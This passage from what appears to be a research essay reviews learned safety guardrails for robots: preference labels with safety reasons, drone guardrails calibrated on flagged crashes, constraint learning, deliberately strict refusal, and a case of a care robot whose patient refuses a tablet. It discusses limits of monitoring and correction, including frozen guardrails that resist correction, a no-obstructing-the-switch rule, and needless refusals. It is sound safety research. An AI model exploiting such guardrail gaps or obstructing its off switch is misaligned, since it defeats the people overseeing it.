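Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, describe a system that does learn an exchange rate. Users watch pairs of clips from a learned simulator of a car-racing game, choose the clip they prefer and say whether safety was the reason. The researchers train one reward model on these answers, and a planner uses it to drive. An ordinary preference might get the label 0.75, and a preference based on safety the label 1. If $D$ is the chosen clip's total reward minus the other's, the model gives the user's choice a probability of $1/(1+e^{-D})$. Training moves this probability towards the label,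 so a label of 0.75 corresponds to a difference of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, whereas a label of 1 pushes the difference as high as training allows.

The safety reasons made the driving safer in the respects users had picked out, but sometimes worsened performance or other aspects of safety. This is value learning in the full sense, and the paper's keywords include "Learning Human Values and Preferences".

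### How many labels a line needs

The drone experiments by Feldman and colleagues provide some of the best quantitative evidence. A person watches simulated flights and stops any that become unsafe. The guardrail stores the state in which each unsafe flight ended, and treats a new state as unsafe if it is close enough to a stored one. Another version also measures how close the new state is to states from safe flights, and it separates safe flights from unsafe ones better.

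To decide what "close enough" means, the researchers measure the distance from each stored failure to its nearest neighbour among the other failures. With 25 failures and a permitted miss rate of 20 per cent, the threshold is the 21st-lowest of these distances. The researchers use the same failures to build and calibrate the guardrail, so they don't have to set any aside. With 25 failures, the lowest miss rate they can guarantee is one in 26, or about 4 per cent.

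In a simulated room with obstacles, a drone crashed in 52 per cent of flights under its original controller. A guardrail learned from 25 crashes reduced this to 14 per cent in a test of 50 flights. Whenever the planned path entered the suspected unsafe region, a backup controller steered the drone towards the path of an earlier safe flight. When the researchers instead made the region a constraint inside the planner, the drone still crashed in 32 per cent of flights, because the planner avoided the region but hit the corners of obstacles that the region didn't cover. This counts against designs that put a learned guardrail inside the search, as LeCun's does.

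Twenty-five failures is encouragingly few, but the drone's state had only nine numbers. For a drone that steered by camera, one author watched 200 simulated flights and flagged 45 as unsafe. The researchers compressed each image to 400 numbers and built the guardrail from 30 unsafe and 100 safe flights. On average, the guardrail stayed within its permitted miss rate. V-JEPA 2's latent state has about 900 times as many numbers as each compressed image, and there are far more ways for people to be harmed than for a drone to miss a gate.

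The variety of failures probably matters more than the size of the state. The guardrail often missed collisions with the pillars on one side of the room when no training flight had started on that side. Under the paper's bound, a guardrail calibrated to miss 5 per cent of failures could miss as many as 77 per cent if half of all later failures were of a kind absent from the labels.

Other methods are designed to get more from each label. *TraCeS* (2025) uses one label per run and infers which steps were to blame. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) states that existing methods may need many demonstrations, and chooses starting points and goals that should make new demonstrations more informative. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) uses feedback on longer stretches of behaviour, but still needs a label for every state in some environments.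 Its labels came from a program that had access to the true cost function. These studies don't show how many labels designers would need for a concept on which sensible people disagree.

Designers can also learn a constraint from people who behave safely, without recording any failures. But Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that the learned constraint depends on what the demonstrator can do. If a driver avoids trees, the method learns the larger set of states from which that car could no longer avoid hitting one, rather than where the trees are. A nurse with quick hands might safely let a glass slide close to the edge of a table. A constraint learned from her could be too lenient for a robot that takes a second longer to react.

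### Erring towards refusal

If refusing a plan is safe, designers can allow for errors in the line between acceptable and unacceptable plans by deliberately drawing it too strictly. They can't do the same with a ranking of outcomes, because overrating one outcome means underrating another.

The method in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) learns a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one, with a level of confidence the user chooses. It also indicates when there are too few demonstrations to reach that level. The calibrated filters that Mootz and colleagues tested in the maze also miss fewer hazards but make more needless refusals.

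This is a good reply to the collapse argument when the robot can keep still. It also offers a way to handle two labellers with different standards. Feldman and colleagues suggest building a separate unsafe region for each labeller and avoiding both regions. For a drone, this might mean flying higher above the table.

The reply fails when refusing can also do harm. The nurse thinks a missed tablet harms the woman, and the daughter thinks taking it does. A robot that has to satisfy both can neither give the tablet nor withhold it. Deciding whose view to follow, or how to balance the two, is a question about values.

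### Pointing to a concept the model already has

A model trained to predict the world may learn a concept the guardrail needs because that concept is useful for prediction. Labels might then only have to identify the concept, rather than teach it. Bengio's proposal relies on something like this, since its predictor would learn what "harm" means by explaining what people write.

Wentworth gives a reason for some optimism. Trees form a pattern that recurs in many places, and we can learn something about other trees by examining one. Even an alien with a very different model of the world could recognise the pattern. If a model had 1,000 clearly separate concepts, ten well-chosen yes-or-no answers could in principle identify one of them, since each could halve the number remaining.

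But, as with the diamond in the vault, answers cannot distinguish between two concepts that fit all of them, however many answers there are. A concept also may not correspond to anything in the world. Wentworth's example is a person who cares about the happiness of ghosts. People do suffer injuries and illness, so harm is real in a way that ghosts are not, but it may be a loose collection of patterns grouped by what people care about.

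It can also be difficult to point a guardrail at the right information when the model already contains it. Yoo and Skapars found that they needed new labels for each new kind of lie.

### A patient who refuses her tablet

Suppose the woman's evening tablet is bitter and makes her feel sick, and tonight she tells the robot she won't take it. Her doctor thinks she should. The robot has a narrow guardrail with four rules: never give her medicine without her agreement, never exceed the prescribed dose, never tell her anything false about her treatment, and never obstruct the switch.

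| Plan | Verdict | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Hold her still and put the tablet in her mouth | Forbidden | Whether she agreed |
| Crush it into her tea without telling her | Forbidden | What is in the tea and what she knows |
| Tell her that it is a vitamin | Forbidden | What the tablet is |
| Give her two tomorrow to make up for it | Forbidden | The prescription and a count |
| Accept her refusal and offer it once more later | Permitted | Whether the plan breaks any rule |
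| Ask every ten minutes until she gives in | Unsettled | When persuasion becomes pressure |
| Tell the nurse, although she asked it not to | Unsettled | Her privacy against her health |
| Let her miss a third day in a row | Unsettled | The danger of missing it against her comfort and freedom |

The guardrail can rule out the worst plans without an estimate of how much good the tablet does or how bad the sickness is. It requires facts, some of which are hard to read from a latent state, but it doesn't require weighing one good against another.

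The people who wrote the rule about agreement have already chosen to put the woman's freedom ahead of her health, which seems right for an adult who understands what she is refusing. If she has dementia and no longer remembers what the tablet is for, her family and doctor might reasonably give her refusal less weight. An exception for such cases would require the guardrail to estimate how well she understands, and somebody would have to decide how much understanding is enough.

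The three unsettled plans break none of the four rules, so the robot may carry out any of them, and it chooses among them by task cost. If that cost measures only how many tablets are left in the box, the robot will probably nag her all evening. A narrow guardrail therefore leaves much of the weighing to whoever sets the task. Designers could have the robot ask a person whenever no rule settles the matter, but here asking the nurse is one of the unsettled plans.

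### What freezing changes

Freezing a trained guardrail protects it from drift. A guardrail that kept learning from the woman's reactions might treat her silence as approval, even if she was silent because she was tired of arguing or because the robot had sedated her. Wang and colleagues describe the general danger that a world model's mistakes affect the robot's actions, which in turn affect the observations the model later learns from. The guarantee from conformal calibration also requires the guardrail to be frozen.

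Once a guardrail is frozen, people can no longer correct it by objecting. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the robot can keep learning about the person's reward from what she does. They also study a version in which the robot has a learning phase and is then deployed to act alone. After deployment it gets no more information about the reward, so the best it can do is maximise its average estimate of it. Freezing a guardrail similarly ends the learning phase. If the labellers misunderstood what frightens frail people, the robot will repeat their mistake at every visit until the manufacturer releases a new version.

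*Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) takes the opposite approach and updates the safety constraint from human feedback while the robot is running. A compromise would be to let people tighten the guardrail immediately but require an inspection before anyone loosens it. This would be easy with the drone guardrail, because with a fixed distance threshold, new flagged states can only enlarge the forbidden region. But it would work badly where refusing is dangerous, since a few objections from the daughter might stop the robot from ever giving the tablet again.

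Freezing also makes it more important who chose the labels. In the drone experiments, one of the authors did the labelling. For a household robot, it would probably be someone the manufacturer hired, who had never met the woman. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* observes that when the costs are hard-wired, people can still change what the system is trying to do only through the configurator, which sets the costs' weights. The woman would live with a stranger's judgement and could influence it only through a module that the manufacturer also designed. Publishing the labelling instructions and a sample of the labels would at least let her family see what the manufacturer decided and object to it.

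### Injury, loss of control, deception and harm

The argument that training a guardrail amounts to learning human values is weakest for physical injury. Instruments can measure force and distance, doctors can record wounds, and stopping is usually safe. People have to decide how much risk to accept, but they can do so once and write down a number, as they do with speed limits. Calling this value learning would make the term too broad.

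For loss of control, the answer depends on how broadly designers define control. A simulator can label whether the robot would stop if the woman reached for the switch, because that is a question of fact. If control also means that she still has enough worthwhile options in her life, the labels depend partly on values, since someone must choose which options count and whose control takes priority.

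Deception mostly raises the pointing problem. The guardrail has to represent what the woman believes and whether those beliefs are true, which may be extremely difficult. But it has to do little weighing of goods as long as the rule covers a short list of subjects, such as her medicine and the switch. It has to do more if the designers want exceptions, such as letting the robot keep quiet about a surprise party.

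The argument largely succeeds for harm in the general sense of leaving someone worse off overall. A guardrail can't determine whether the woman is better off sick and treated or comfortable and untreated unless it has learned or been given a way to compare the two. Its designers can break general harm down into narrower rules and accept that the rules will miss some harms. Otherwise they are doing value learning, and they should give the woman a way to correct what the guardrail has learned about her.
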